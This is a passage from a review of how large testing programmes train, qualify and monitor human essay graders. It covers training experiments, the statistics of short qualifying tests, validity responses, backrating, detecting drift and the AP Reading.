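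All the graders used the same material. For each of four criteria (ideas, organisation, style and conventions), they read the rubric, studied 18 annotated anchors, and scored ten practice essays, reading the explanation for each essay right after scoring it. The self-paced graders also met one-on-one with a trainer twice. The others discussed the anchors and practice essays at length in teams of about ten. Group training took nine hours, and most of the self-paced graders finished in six.

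Afterwards, all the graders scored the same 50 essays. Four experts who had helped develop the test had already scored these independently, and Raczynski kept only essays on which at least three of the four agreed. The graders matched the agreed score on roughly 71% to 76% of the essays, depending on the criterion, and almost all their other scores were off by one point.

The two kinds of training produced nearly the same accuracy. On organisation, for example, the estimated difference was less than one percentage point, with a margin of error of about three points. The extra three hours of discussion may have added a little accuracy but are unlikely to have added ten points. With only six teams, an unusually good or bad trainer could also have affected the comparison. Both groups had the same anchors, practice essays and immediate explanations, so the result suggests that discussion adds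 little once graders have those.

The graders did much worse on essays where the experts had disagreed. In Raczynski's model, a self-paced grader has a 79% chance of matching the ideas score when the experts were unanimous, and a 63% chance when one expert was a point away. He had already dropped the essays that split the experts evenly, so live essays would probably be harder still. An expert had dissented on only a quarter to a third of the training anchors. Raczynski suggests including more of these essays in training, which seems sensible, but he didn't test it.

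The experiment can't show how much either kind of training improved the graders, because all of them were trained. Comparing their 71% to 76% with the 64.7% from the earlier project doesn't show this either, because the earlier figure comes from different essays on a different test, and the graders had trained for that test too.

A 1998 study by Weigle, which Raczynski also reviews, compared sixteen graders' scoring before and after training. They scored essays, studied expert-scored examples and discussed the difficult ones, and then scored essays again. They became more consistent with themselves but still differed in severity. Because all sixteen had the training, some of the improvement could have come from practice at scoring. Weigle didn't measure whether their scores moved closer to an expert's.

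Weigle's result is almost the reverse of the Dutch one, in which sample texts made students more alike in severity but not much more consistent. This may be because, without the sample texts, the Dutch students had no shared idea of what a given number meant, and examples could fix that quickly. It is harder to explain why nobody has settled the matter with the obvious experiment of training some essay graders and not others, then comparing both groups with the same consensus scores.

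### How long the gains last

Experiments tend to test graders soon after training. Raczynski's graders scored their 50 essays immediately, then graded live essays for about a day and a half, but his accuracy figures cover only those 50.

A few researchers waited longer to test people. Borman tested people one week after training and again two weeks later, but he found no gain in accuracy, so his study can't show whether gains last. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested people straight after training and again after a month. Latham, Wexley and Pursell (1975), in *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior*, randomly assigned 60 managers at a large company to a workshop, a group discussion or no training, and six months later had them rate job candidates on videotape.

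The trained managers still made fewer errors after six months, but the test didn't measure accuracy. According to Raczynski's account, each manager saw one of two versions of each candidate. For instance, a candidate might begin the interview well and fade in one version, and begin badly and improve in the other. Trained managers gave both versions about the same average rating, while untrained managers did so for only one of the four candidates. The study still suggests that a habit learned in training can last for months.

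McClellan notes that graders at ETS may repeat a shorter version of the training before each scoring shift, in addition to the usual recalibration.

The test material also tends to resemble the training material. Raczynski's anchors and test essays came from one pool of about 175 answers to the same question. In the experiment by Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, the training and test videos both showed office staff at work. All three tests used the same five samples of work, with the days in a different order, so people may have remembered some of them. Their accuracy on the list of film events also rose with each test regardless of training, apparently because they were becoming familiar with the film.

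Trained essay graders normally go on to score other questions, and perhaps other kinds of writing. The closest evidence on whether training carries over is again from the Dutch students, whose consistency held up on letters about a new topic but slipped on letters of a different kind. That evidence is about anchors, and training might carry over better or worse.

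## What does passing a qualifying test show?

Training doesn't work equally well for everyone, so large programmes test graders before letting them score live work. Most programmes use short sets of pre-scored responses, so the results depend heavily on luck.

### The rules programmes use

Massachusetts gives graders two chances to pass the qualifying test for a question. Anyone who fails both may not grade that question but isn't banned from grading others, according to the state education department's page *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*.

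In Texas, graders who fail the qualifying test may not score responses for STAAR, the state's school tests. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), staff base the practice and qualifying sets on educator-approved anchor responses, which are meant to be clear examples of each score. In live grading, software scores the English-language responses first and sends at least a quarter of them to people. These include responses it scored with low confidence, often because they lie on the border between two scores. Texas graders may therefore qualify on clear responses and then grade a disproportionate number of difficult ones.

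NAEP sets a higher pass mark for shorter scales, probably because graders are more likely to agree by chance on them. NCES requires 90% exact agreement on questions with two score points, 80% on those with three, and 70% on those with four, five or six. A grader who picked at random between two scores would get at least seven out of ten right 17% of the time, but at least nine right only 1% of the time. With four possible scores, a random guesser would get at least seven right less than 1% of the time, so a 70% pass mark is enough to exclude almost all guessers.

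At ETS, which runs the GRE, graders take a calibration test at the start of every shift. According to McClellan, ETS usually retrains a grader who falls short of the required agreement and offers one more attempt. A second failure keeps the grader out for that shift only.

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) describes the qualifying rule for English tests that about 1.7 million students in 11 US states and territories took in 2017. For short answers worth 0 to 2 points, graders had to match the consensus score on 70% of the responses in at least one of two ten-response sets. They also failed a set if any of their scores was two points off. NAEP would have required 80% on a scale of this length.

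### How often a ten-response test gets it wrong

Suppose a grader matches the consensus score on a proportion *p* of all responses, and each response in the test is an independent draw. The chance of getting at least seven out of ten right is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=7}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

A grader who is right 80% of the time passes 88% of the time, and one who is right only 60% of the time passes 38% of the time. If graders get a second, independent attempt, these chances rise to 99% and 62%. The second attempt admits nearly all the good graders who were unlucky the first time, but also many weak ones.

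The table compares this test with some alternatives. The last column is for a group in which half of the trainees are right 60% of the time and the other half 80% of the time. It gives the proportion of passing trainees who come from the better half.

| Test | Pass rate, 60% accurate | Pass rate, 70% accurate | Pass rate, 80% accurate | Better graders among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 responses, 7 to pass | 38% | 65% | 88% | 70% |
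| The same, with two attempts | 62% | 88% | 99% | 61% |
| 10 responses, 8 to pass | 17% | 38% | 68% | 80% |
| 20 responses, 14 to pass | 25% | 61% | 91% | 79% |
| 50 responses, 35 to pass | 10% | 57% | 97% | 91% |
| 100 responses, 70 to pass | 2% | 55% | 99% | 98% |

Without a test, half the graders would come from the better group. A ten-response test with two attempts raises that share to only 61%.

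Raising the pass mark to eight keeps out more weak graders, but a third of the good ones then fail their first attempt. Lengthening the test reduces both kinds of mistake. It doesn't help much with a grader whose accuracy is exactly 70%, because their chance of passing stays a little above one half at any length. This matters less, since such a grader is borderline anyway.

The weak grader passes 62% of the time with two attempts at ten responses, but only 25% of the time with one attempt at twenty. The better grader's chance falls from 99% to 91%. Anyone who needs both attempts at the shorter test reads twenty responses either way. Which test is preferable depends on how hard it is to find graders and how quickly supervisors would notice a weak one during live grading. Over 1,000 responses, the weak grader gets about 400 wrong and the better grader about 200.

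Real attempts aren't independent. Retraining after a failure is meant to help graders do better on the next set, but a grader who still misreads the rubric after retraining will probably make the same mistake again.

A passing score also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the grader makes. Suppose a ten-response set on a scale from 0 to 2 has three 0s, four 1s and three 2s. A grader who gives a 1 to every response that deserves a 2, and scores the rest correctly, gets seven out of ten. No score is two points off, so the grader would pass under the rule Palermo describes. In live grading, no student could get full marks from this person. A supervisor who looked at the ten scores individually would have a good chance of spotting the problem, but one who saw only "70%, passed" would have no way to detect it.

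A grader's chance of passing also depends on which responses are in the test. A grader who can match 90% of the scores in an easy set and 70% in a hard one has a 99% chance of passing the easy set and a 65% chance of passing the hard one. In Palermo's data, differences between responses accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy and differences between graders for only 3%, so sets could realistically differ in difficulty. ETS tells programmes to check that one qualifying test isn't significantly harder than another, and to estimate how consistently the same person would pass or fail each test.

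### Why the scores are unreliable

Attali (2019) argues in *Rater Certification Tests* that qualifying tests should be expected to have fairly low reliability, and reports data that support this. Reliability means how similar a grader's score would be on another test of the same kind. Palermo attributes the low reliability largely to short tests, since many programmes use no more than two sets of ten responses.

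The similarity of the candidates also matters. If graders' true accuracy has an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, then the reliability of a test with *n* responses is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \dfrac{\mu(1-\mu)-\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that after training, graders are right 75% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. A ten-response test then has a reliability of about 0.12, and a 75-response test about 0.50. If the standard deviation were ten points, the ten-response test's reliability would be 0.36. Good training makes graders more alike, so it lowers the reliability of the test that follows it. Among well-trained graders, a score of nine out of ten rather than eight is therefore very weak evidence of who is better.

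### Do qualifying scores predict live accuracy?

In an ETS study, *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, Ricker-Pedley (2011) had 45 graders score a calibration set of 75 responses to a retired GRE essay question, then 100 more that stood in for live work. ETS had settled the correct scores beforehand. Graders who were more accurate on the calibration set were also more accurate on the 100 later responses. The link was stronger for longer calibration tests, but even a ten-response test had what she calls a reasonable correlation with later accuracy.

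She also checked how often a ten-response test gave graders the same pass or fail result as the full 75-response test. The results matched 87% of the time, which is equivalent to the tests disagreeing on about six of the 45 graders. How good this is depends on how many graders passed the full test. If 40 of the 45 had passed it, admitting everybody would have matched its results 89% of the time.

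Ricker-Pedley also examined a stricter rule, under which a grader with any discrepant score (one far from the correct score) fails. This rule predicted exact agreement on the later responses better, but its results were much less consistent on short tests, as one would expect when the mistake is rare. A grader who gives a discrepant score on one response in 25 has a 34% chance of giving at least one in a ten-response test and a 95% chance in a 75-response test. Of two equally good graders, one may therefore pass the short test while the other fails because of one unlucky response.

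Palermo's study is much larger and uses real grading. It covers 1,329 graders and their 644,670 scores on validity responses hidden in their live work. On average, graders were off by 0.15 points, equivalent to a one-point error on about one response in seven. Graders who had done better in qualifying were slightly more accurate. Each extra percentage point of agreement in the qualifying sets was associated with a reduction of less than 0.001 points in average error. The expected difference between a grader who qualified with 100% and one who qualified with 70% is therefore fewer than three one-point errors per hundred responses.

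Large misses in qualifying also helped slightly to predict error in live grading. Some graders gave a score two points off in one qualifying set, failed it, and qualified by passing the other. Their average error in live grading was 0.02 points higher than that of graders with the same rate of exact agreement and no such miss, equivalent to about two extra one-point errors per hundred responses. Palermo suggests that a large miss may mean the grader hasn't understood the criteria as well as others.

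These effects are small, but qualifying scores still predicted accuracy better than a CV did. Scoring experience, level of education and current work as a teacher made no difference to accuracy. But all the graders had a four-year degree, so the study doesn't show whether people without one would do worse. Palermo, who works for the test-scoring company Measurement Incorporated, argues that states should reconsider rules that require experienced graders or teachers, because those rules add cost.

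The weak link between qualifying and live accuracy could have several causes. The qualifying tests were short, so their scores are noisy. The graders may also have been similar to each other. Palermo interprets the small differences between them this way, and credits training, qualifying and monitoring together. Finally, the test may have been most useful for screening out people, who then don't appear in the data.

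### The graders who failed

Programmes don't let people grade live responses if they fail the qualifying test, so nobody finds out how accurate they would have been. The correlation between qualifying scores and live accuracy has to be calculated from the people who passed, and their scores are all fairly close together, which statisticians call restriction of range.

Here are eight invented graders who took a ten-response test with a pass mark of seven. The last column gives the accuracy each would have in live grading if the programme let everyone grade.

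| Grader | Qualifying score | Result | Accuracy in live grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Fail | 56% |
| 2 | 4 | Fail | 62% |
| 3 | 5 | Fail | 60% |
| 4 | 6 | Fail | 68% |
| 5 | 7 | Pass | 76% |
| 6 | 8 | Pass | 70% |
| 7 | 9 | Pass | 78% |
| 8 | 10 | Pass | 74% |

Across all eight graders, the correlation between qualifying score and accuracy is 0.89, but among the four who passed it is 0.08. A programme with data on only the graders who passed might conclude that its test was worthless, although their average accuracy is 13 points higher than that of the graders who failed.

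ETS recommends two ways of dealing with this. One is a statistical correction of the kind that the psychologist Robert Thorndike set out in 1949. The familiar version is

$$R = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2-1)}}$$

where *r* is the correlation among those who passed and *u* is the standard deviation of qualifying scores among everybody tested, divided by the standard deviation among those who passed. The correction assumes that the relationship between qualifying score and accuracy is a straight line with the same scatter above and below the pass mark. It also needs plenty of graders. In the invented table, it raises 0.08 to only about 0.15, because four graders are too few to show the real slope.

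The other remedy is a special study in which people who fail also score under live conditions, and researchers combine their results with those of the people who passed. This is more expensive but doesn't depend on assumptions about people whose live scoring nobody has observed. The programme would presumably have another grader rescore the responses graded by those who failed, so that no student's result suffered.

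Ricker-Pedley's design comes close, since the 45 graders scored both sets of responses and the essays came from a retired question. But she notes that researchers still need to study pass marks and less controlled conditions. Palermo's review also mentions a 2011 experiment by Suto, Nádas and Bell on marking an international biology exam, which included markers who hadn't met the qualifying standard. Palermo rightly treats this as a departure from normal practice, but a study needs to include such markers to find out whether failing predicts worse marking.

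A full version of the special study would also let programmes use evidence to choose a pass mark. At present, a programme can see the accuracy of graders who scored 70% or above, but not how much accuracy it would lose by accepting 60%, or whether it is rejecting people who would have graded well.

### How often graders should requalify

Attali reports that many programmes require graders to pass a calibration test before every shift. ETS lets each programme decide how often graders take one, based on factors such as the test's stakes and the graders' experience, and asks programmes to collect evidence for their choice where possible.

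*Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) provides the most direct evidence. It studied the effect of calibrating less often, using 46 experienced graders who each scored up to 630 essays from one of two types of question. The effect of calibrating on the first day seemed to last through at least three days of scoring. Wendler and colleagues conclude that daily calibration may not be necessary for the GRE and that reducing it is unlikely to make scoring less accurate.

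The result may not apply to new graders, who have had less time to learn the rubric. The mix of scores in the study also may not have matched what graders see in live work, and accuracy may have depended on the type of question.

Time away from grading seems to matter more. *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?* (Finn, Wendler and colleagues, 2018) found that accuracy in live grading of GRE essays fell as the number of days since the grader's last session increased. Together, the two studies support testing graders when they return from a break rather than every morning of a continuous run, but they don't establish how long a break should trigger a new test.

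Daily tests can also exclude a grader whose accuracy hasn't changed. The grader who is right 80% of the time and has two attempts at a ten-response test before each shift has only about a 1.5% chance of failing both on a given day. Over 20 shifts, though, the chance of being sent home at least once is 25%.

By the same arithmetic, daily testing helps to screen out weak graders. A grader who is right 60% of the time has a 62% chance of qualifying on any one day but only a 9% chance of qualifying five days in a row. Combining the results would give a programme more information, since five daily sets of ten responses amount to a 50-response test. NAEP already keeps each grader's results on every qualifying set, according to NCES.

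Even frequent qualifying tests can miss changes within a shift. Palermo found no overall change in accuracy as graders spent more days on a question, but individual graders varied considerably from day to day and from response to response. Graders also know when they are taking a qualifying test, and may be more careful on it than on their two-hundredth live response of the day.

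## How is drift caught and corrected while grading is under way?

Large programmes also measure graders during live work, usually with checks the graders can't spot. ETS recommends checking as close to real time as possible so that graders get feedback quickly. Otherwise, a grader who has drifted will keep giving wrong scores.

### Validity responses

When a grader scores one of the validity responses hidden in the queue, the system compares the score with the consensus and reports the result to a supervisor. The comparison also shows where on the scale the grader makes errors, such as giving 3s to essays with a consensus score of 4.

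The share of validity responses in the queue is the insertion rate. ETS illustrates the choice of rate with two made-up case studies.

| | Essays for admission to professional school | Short answers in school social studies |
|---|---|---|
| When people grade | Five days a week, all year | Three weeks a year |
| Insertion rate | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |
| Graders per scoring leader | 12 | 6 |
| Responses that get a second score | A random 5% | All |
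| Check on the whole pool | Monthly | Daily |

ETS watches the social studies graders more closely because they work only intermittently. The essay graders are an experienced and stable group, so each of their leaders supervises twice as many people. The time graders spend on validity responses produces no student scores. About 10,000 people a month take the essay test and write two essays each. If 1 in 20 of the responses graders read is a validity response, they read roughly 1,000 of these a month on top of the 20,000 live essays. At 1 in 10, they would read about 2,200. ETS asks programmes to gather experimental evidence on different monitoring plans, especially before they reduce monitoring.

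The consensus scores also need checking. In the essay case study, staff review a validity response if fewer than 60% of graders match its consensus score or at least 3% miss it widely. If the consensus score was wrong, they replace the response. If the response is too close to the border between two scores, they may use it for training instead. As with anchors, removing borderline responses leaves a set that is easier to grade than live work.

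Graders may also start to recognise the validity responses. In Palermo's data, 15,087 validity responses covered 432 questions, or about 35 per question, so a grader who saw ten a day on one question would have seen them all within four days.

### Backrating

Backrating needs no prepared responses, so programmes that can't insert validity responses rely on it heavily. In the ETS essay case study, leaders re-score at least one or two responses per grader in each session and spend more time on graders who have done badly on validity responses. According to NCES, NAEP supervisors re-read about 5% of the responses each grader has scored and can see the score the grader gave.

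Supervisors who re-mark a script can be swayed by seeing the examiner's marks. Baird, Meadows and colleagues (2017) analysed checks on 567 examiners who marked A-levels, the exams that English students take at about 18, in *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems*. Each examiner normally sent ten scripts to a supervisor. Five were photocopies of scripts that the principal examiner had already marked, and every examiner on the same exam paper got the same five. The other five came from the examiner's own pile, and the supervisor re-marked them with the examiner's marks in view.

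On average, the examiners' marks differed from the principal examiner's by 4.3% of the maximum mark and from their supervisors' by 3.2%. They were closer to the supervisor's on 17 of the 22 papers. Baird and colleagues conclude that the supervisors were influenced by the marks they could see, and cite two studies from the 1970s in which second markers agreed less with the first mark when they couldn't see it. The examiners chose which scripts to send, so they may have sent the ones they had marked best, though the researchers doubt they had time to choose so carefully.

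The two checks also gave different results on examiners' accuracy, with a correlation of only 0.60. Supervisors found bigger differences within their own teams than the principal examiner's marks showed, so an examiner could look weak to a supervisor but ordinary by the common standard. Software could reduce the problem by hiding the grader's score until the supervisor has entered one.

### Double scoring

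In double scoring, the system sends a random sample of responses to a second grader, who scores them independently. NAEP double-scores about 5% of responses in its large assessments (about 1,000 of 20,000) and about 25% in its smaller ones (about 500 of 2,000). The percentages differ because precision depends mainly on the number of double-scored responses. If graders agree 80% of the time, 500 double-scored responses are enough to estimate that rate to within about 3.5 percentage points, and 1,000 to within about 2.5.

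If the system pairs graders at random, a grader who disagrees with many different partners is probably the one who has drifted.

### What ten responses a day can show

A grader who scores 200 responses a day at an insertion rate of 1 in 20 sees ten validity responses a day. If the grader's rate of agreement with the consensus has slipped from 80% to 65%, the chance of still getting eight or more of the ten right is about 26%, by the same calculation as for a qualifying test.

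So on about one day in four, the grader appears as accurate as before. A supervisor could investigate everyone who gets seven or fewer right, but on 32% of days that would include a grader whose accuracy is still 80%.

The table shows some rules that raise fewer false alarms.

| Validity responses | Supervisor investigates at | Chance of investigating a grader at 80% | Chance of investigating a grader at 65% |
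|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (one day at 1 in 20) | 6 or fewer right | 12% | 49% |
| 20 (one day at 1 in 10) | 13 or fewer right | 9% | 58% |
| 50 (five days at 1 in 20) | 36 or fewer right | 11% | 88% |
| 100 (five days at 1 in 10) | 74 or fewer right | 9% | 98% |

Pooling five days of results catches the drifted grader 88% of the time, with about the same false alarm rate as the one-day rule. But by the end of the fifth day, the grader has scored 950 live responses and made about 140 more mistakes than before. If the grader starts to drift on the fourth day, the pool mixes three good days with two bad ones, and the five-day rule catches the change less than half the time.

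If supervisors applied the one-day rule every day instead, the drifted grader would almost certainly trigger it within a week, but a grader still at 80% would also have a 47% chance of triggering it. One reasonable compromise is to backrate more of a grader's work after a bad day, and to wait for several days of data before doing anything drastic.

Pooling results across graders reveals shared drift faster. A leader's 12 graders together score 120 validity responses in a day. If the accuracy of all 12 fell from 80% to 65%, the expected number right would drop from 96 to 78, and a supervisor who investigated at 87 or fewer would catch the drop on the first day more than 95% of the time. If only one grader's accuracy fell that much, the expected total would drop to 94.5, and nobody would notice.

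Even a lot of data may not be enough to tell similarly accurate graders apart. Palermo had an average of 485 validity scores per grader but could distinguish only 494 of the 1,329 graders from the average, 273 of them more accurate and 221 less.

### Comparing one year with another

When a question appears again in a later year, a programme can mix old responses into the new queue and check whether current graders give them the same scores. NAEP does this to keep its trends comparable. In the ETS essay case study, graders re-score 2,000 essays from the previous three years without knowing which ones are old. Staff investigate if the average new score for any original score point differs from it by more than 0.25, for example if essays that originally got a 2 now average above 2.25 or below 1.75.

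The way programmes choose old responses for rescoring can make drift appear where there is none. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) explain in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that programmes often select a fixed number of responses at each score and then analyse them as if they were a random sample.

Here is an invented example with a two-point scale. Last year, graders gave 800 responses a 1 and 200 responses a 2. Other graders then regraded the responses and moved 80 of the 1s up to a 2 and 80 of the 2s down to a 1, so the average stayed the same. This year, the programme's graders regrade 100 of the old 1s and 100 of the old 2s. They apply the standard exactly as before, so they move 10% of the 1s up and 40% of the 2s down. The average falls from 1.50 to 1.35, and the graders appear to have become harsher.

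Donoghue and Sgammato group responses by original score and compare each group's scores this year with the second scores that such responses got in the original year. In the example, regrading gave a different score to 10% of the 1s and 40% of the 2s in both years, so there is no drift. In their simulations, this method detected drift well and raised few false alarms, while the usual analysis was not effective. The method works only if the programme double-scored a sample in the original year and kept the results.

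The rule in the ETS case study seems open to the same problem. An essay that originally got a 5 on a five-point scale can't score higher when regraded. If today's graders give 30% of those essays a 4, the average falls by 0.30 and staff investigate, even if a second grading in the original year would have produced just as many 4s.

If the drift is real, a programme can adjust the new scores. NCIEA describes shifting them by the difference between the two groups' average scores on the same responses. The aim is only to make the two years comparable, so it doesn't matter which group was more accurate. Donoghue and Sgammato mention treating the question as if it were a different one in each year, or dropping it. Adjusting scores after a false alarm would add an error to every student's score.

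### When the whole pool drifts

The checks respond differently when graders drift together. Suppose that graders become harsher.

| Check | One grader becomes harsher | The whole pool becomes harsher |
|---|---|---|
| Validity responses | That grader's accuracy falls | Everyone's accuracy falls |
| Backrating | The leader disagrees with that grader | Visible only if the leader hasn't drifted too |
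| Double scoring | Partners disagree with that grader | Nothing changes |
| Re-scoring old responses | The average barely moves | Old responses get lower scores |

Of these checks, only validity responses can quickly show both kinds of drift, and they depend on consensus scores that stay fixed. If the current leaders choose new validity responses every year and score them by their own standard, accuracy will look stable even as that standard drifts.

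In the ETS essay case study, staff calculate QWK for the grader pool every month and compare it with the previous two years. Agreement with the consensus has ranged from 0.78 to 0.85, and agreement between graders from 0.73 to 0.83. Staff investigate any figure that falls outside its range or moves in the same direction for several months. They check more often when many new graders join or a new kind of test taker arrives. Small, steady shifts in scoring lower QWK only slightly, so it would also be worth tracking whether graders score above or below the consensus on average.

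A problem across the pool usually needs a different remedy from a problem with one grader. If most graders start to confuse a 2 with a 3, ETS suggests giving the whole pool a training set on that distinction. The pool may also need more sample responses or a revised rubric, for example if students have begun to answer in a way that the anchors don't cover. If graders misscore one validity response but do well on the others, the consensus score for that response may be wrong.

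### What happens to the grader and the scores

The mildest correction for an individual grader is a message from the scoring leader about a particular response. If the errors continue, ETS recommends training aimed at that weakness. A grader who still falls below the programme's threshold may have to stop until they improve, or may lose the job. ETS asks programmes to write down these thresholds and the conditions for returning to grading in advance. In the A-level system that Baird and colleagues studied, a supervisor who had doubts about an examiner after ten scripts asked for more, and the exam board could dismiss the examiner if the doubts remained.

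Retraining a grader does not correct the scores they have already given. ETS says that a programme may need to check a sample of the work already scored, or cancel the grader's scores and have others redo them. In the social studies case study, the programme may cancel and redo scores if the pool as a whole performs too poorly.

The programme also has to decide how far back to re-score. Suppose a grader gets 8, 8, 8, 6 and 6 out of 10 validity responses right on five successive days. These results are too few to show whether accuracy fell on the fourth day, because a grader who was 72% accurate all week could easily produce them. To find out whether and when accuracy fell, senior graders could re-score 40 live responses from each day. That would be 200 readings, or about one day's work, whereas re-scoring the whole week would take nearly five.

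### How much graders drift, and whether correction works

The average drift in large programmes seems to be small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises research by Palermo and two colleagues on tests that several US states gave from 2016 to 2018. Scoring in mathematics was fairly stable. Graders became slightly harsher on short English answers and some essay traits, and moderately more lenient on other essay traits. The cumulative effect was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

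That figure is reassuring about students' overall results, but it covers whole tests and average students. Opposite drifts on different essay traits partly cancel in the total, so a school that used the separate trait scores might see a larger change. The company was also studying its own field of business, although the research appeared in an academic journal.

Within a single scoring session, graders can drift towards the mean. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, found this when they estimated graders' severity in five successive periods of scoring for California's Golden State Examination. If harsh graders become milder and mild ones harsher, they agree more, but the average they move towards may still be wrong. Some of the movement may also be a statistical effect, because the graders who look most extreme in the first period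 do so partly by chance.

Hoskens and Wilson also tried to test whether feedback corrects drift. They gave information about drift to the table leaders, who interpreted it and passed it on to their graders, and planned to compare these graders with a control group. The comparison failed, and the researchers believed the two conditions had contaminated each other through the table leaders.

A control group is important here because graders tend to improve after a bad day whether or not anybody corrects them. Suppose 12 graders are each consistently right 80% of the time, and a supervisor messages anyone who gets six or fewer right out of ten in a day. On about four days in five, at least one grader will get a message even though their underlying accuracy hasn't changed. That grader can expect to get eight right the next day, and the supervisor will probably think the message worked.

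The GRE experiment by Wendler and colleagues comes close to a test of recalibration, but it was designed to find out how often graders need to calibrate, not how recalibration affects graders who have already drifted. Finn and colleagues found that accuracy fell after a break, but their finding does not show whether recalibrating restores it.

The evidence for feedback during scoring is better. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, ran two experiments with newly trained graders. Some received no feedback, while others received immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses, either as a written explanation of the correct score or as a form listing the response's strengths and weaknesses. Feedback made graders more accurate, and the form worked at least as well as the written explanation. Because these graders were still learning, the experiments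 show that feedback speeds up learning but not whether it reverses drift. A quarter of responses is also about five times the 1 in 20 rate in the ETS essay case study.

Attali's method keeps the cost down by producing feedback during regular scoring. The system picks some responses, has a group of graders score them and explain their scores, and then shows a summary to the other graders. This could work well against one grader's drift. If the whole pool had drifted, though, graders would learn the drifted standard from the feedback, so a programme would still need some scores from outside the pool.

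*Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback* (Wendler, Leusner and colleagues, 2019) reports telephone interviews with 36 experienced ETS graders. The graders found feedback on accuracy useful when it was immediate and concise and explained why a score was wrong. They wanted it inside the scoring system, on the screen or through a link. They valued feedback from scoring leaders however it reached them, but found information about their speed hard to use without context. Less experienced graders wanted feedback more often.

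## Do graders need to be in the same room?

Testing organisations used to bring graders together in a hall or scoring centre, train them in groups and hand them stacks of paper. Software now lets graders train, qualify and score at home. This saves travel and time but removes much of the discussion that many graders think they learn from.

### The AP Reading

Advanced Placement (AP) is a programme of college-level courses and exams for American high school students, run by College Board. A computer scores the multiple-choice questions, and teachers and college lecturers score the essays, problems and artworks every June at the AP Reading. In 2025, more than 31,000 educators scored more than 20 million responses, or about 650 each, according to College Board's *2025 AP Exams* (2025). Some worked online and others worked in Kansas City, Salt Lake City, Tampa or Cleveland (College Board, *AP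 Reading 2025 Is Under Way*, 2025). More than 5,000 of the educators, about one in six, were new to the Reading.

Each subject has a chief reader, who is responsible for the whole exam. Question leaders each run the scoring of one question, table leaders each supervise about eight readers, and the readers score the responses. A statistics teacher explains in Math Medic's *My Big 3 Takeaways After Being an AP Exam Reader* that each reader scores only one question in an exam booklet, so nobody can decide a student's result alone.

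The leaders choose benchmark samples, AP's name for anchor responses, before the readers arrive. The Washington Examiner's *An inside look at Advanced Placement test grading*, by a leader on an exam with three essay questions, describes the process. On the first morning, three teachers and a former teacher who worked for ETS read random essays and wrote their scores and opinions on Post-it notes. The leaders then settled on five to ten samples for each score point on each question, which would be 45 to 90 essays per question on a nine-point scale.

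Readers then learn the standard the leaders set. According to ETS's *Frequently Asked Questions About General AP Reading Information*, all readers get the same required training for a question, whether they work on site or at home. They complete self-paced modules, study the benchmarks, and practise on responses that come with the leaders' explanations. They finish with a calibration set of pre-scored responses, and a scoring leader coaches them on the results.

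On site, readers do much of this together at their tables. Best of SNO's *What is it like to be an AP reader*, a piece of student journalism, describes a first day when the table reads sample responses and the table leader guides a discussion of how to score each one. By the second day, readers in most subjects score alone. In Best of SNO's *A behind the scenes peek into AP Reading*, an experienced reader says table leaders flag trainees who are even one point off on a practice response and give them a special meeting and more training.

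During live scoring, table leaders backread some of each reader's work, and the software adds validity responses to the queue. Readers can see a meter of their own accuracy. The Glen Echo's *Inside AP Scoring* (2026) reports that mental fatigue makes some readers less accurate by the third or fourth day, so table members each score a sample essay with a partner. Partner scoring, like double scoring, doesn't detect drift that both partners share unless the essay already has a consensus score.

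Table leaders once had weaker evidence of accuracy. An AP reader writing in Inside Higher Ed was told that the table was slightly more accurate than the room average, and asked what accuracy could mean for essays. The table leader replied that a computer could predict essay scores from the multiple-choice section, and mentioned a correlation of 0.4. That correlation accounts for only 16% of the variation in essay scores. Such predictions might reveal that a table was far too generous over thousands of essays, but they couldn't show whether a particular essay deserved its score.

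AP readers on site and at home now do much the same work on a screen, and the main difference is whether other readers are in the room with them. Education Commission of the States describes an earlier Reading at which more than 25 million responses were processed almost entirely by hand. By 2024, according to College Board's *2024 AP Reading Schedule*, everyone scored on a computer, on site or at home. For 2026, ETS's *AP Reader Chat*, a help page for readers, lists guides for five sites (Cincinnati, Cleveland, Kansas City, Louisville and Tampa) and one for readers at home, along with instructions for working together on Zoom.

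### Scoring without a room

In distributed online scoring, graders can work anywhere with a suitable computer, and software does jobs that trainers and clerks used to do. Graders train and take the qualifying test on screen, and the software marks the test immediately. It then sends them live responses to the questions they have qualified on, and they can pass unusual responses to a supervisor. Supervisors monitor each grader's results on validity responses and phone or message them when something looks wrong.

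Testing organisations can recruit graders more widely if they train them online. Knoch, Fairbairn and Huisman studied training for the British Council's Aptis English test in *An evaluation of an online rater training program*. They note that many organisations running large language tests struggle to hold regular workshops for new graders around the world, and that online training reaches people in more places.

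Routing also lets a programme split a student's paper between graders. Suppose an examiner gives one mark too few on every question of a five-question paper. If this examiner marks the whole paper, the student loses five marks. If five examiners mark one question each, the harsh examiner affects five times as many students but takes only one mark from each, and a generous examiner may cancel that loss.

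### Online standardisation in England

England's exam boards have moved most examiner training, which they call standardisation, online. In *Online standardisation* (2018), a study for the exams regulator Ofqual, Morin, Holmes and Black report that online training is now the most common form for the assistant examiners who mark GCSEs and A-levels.

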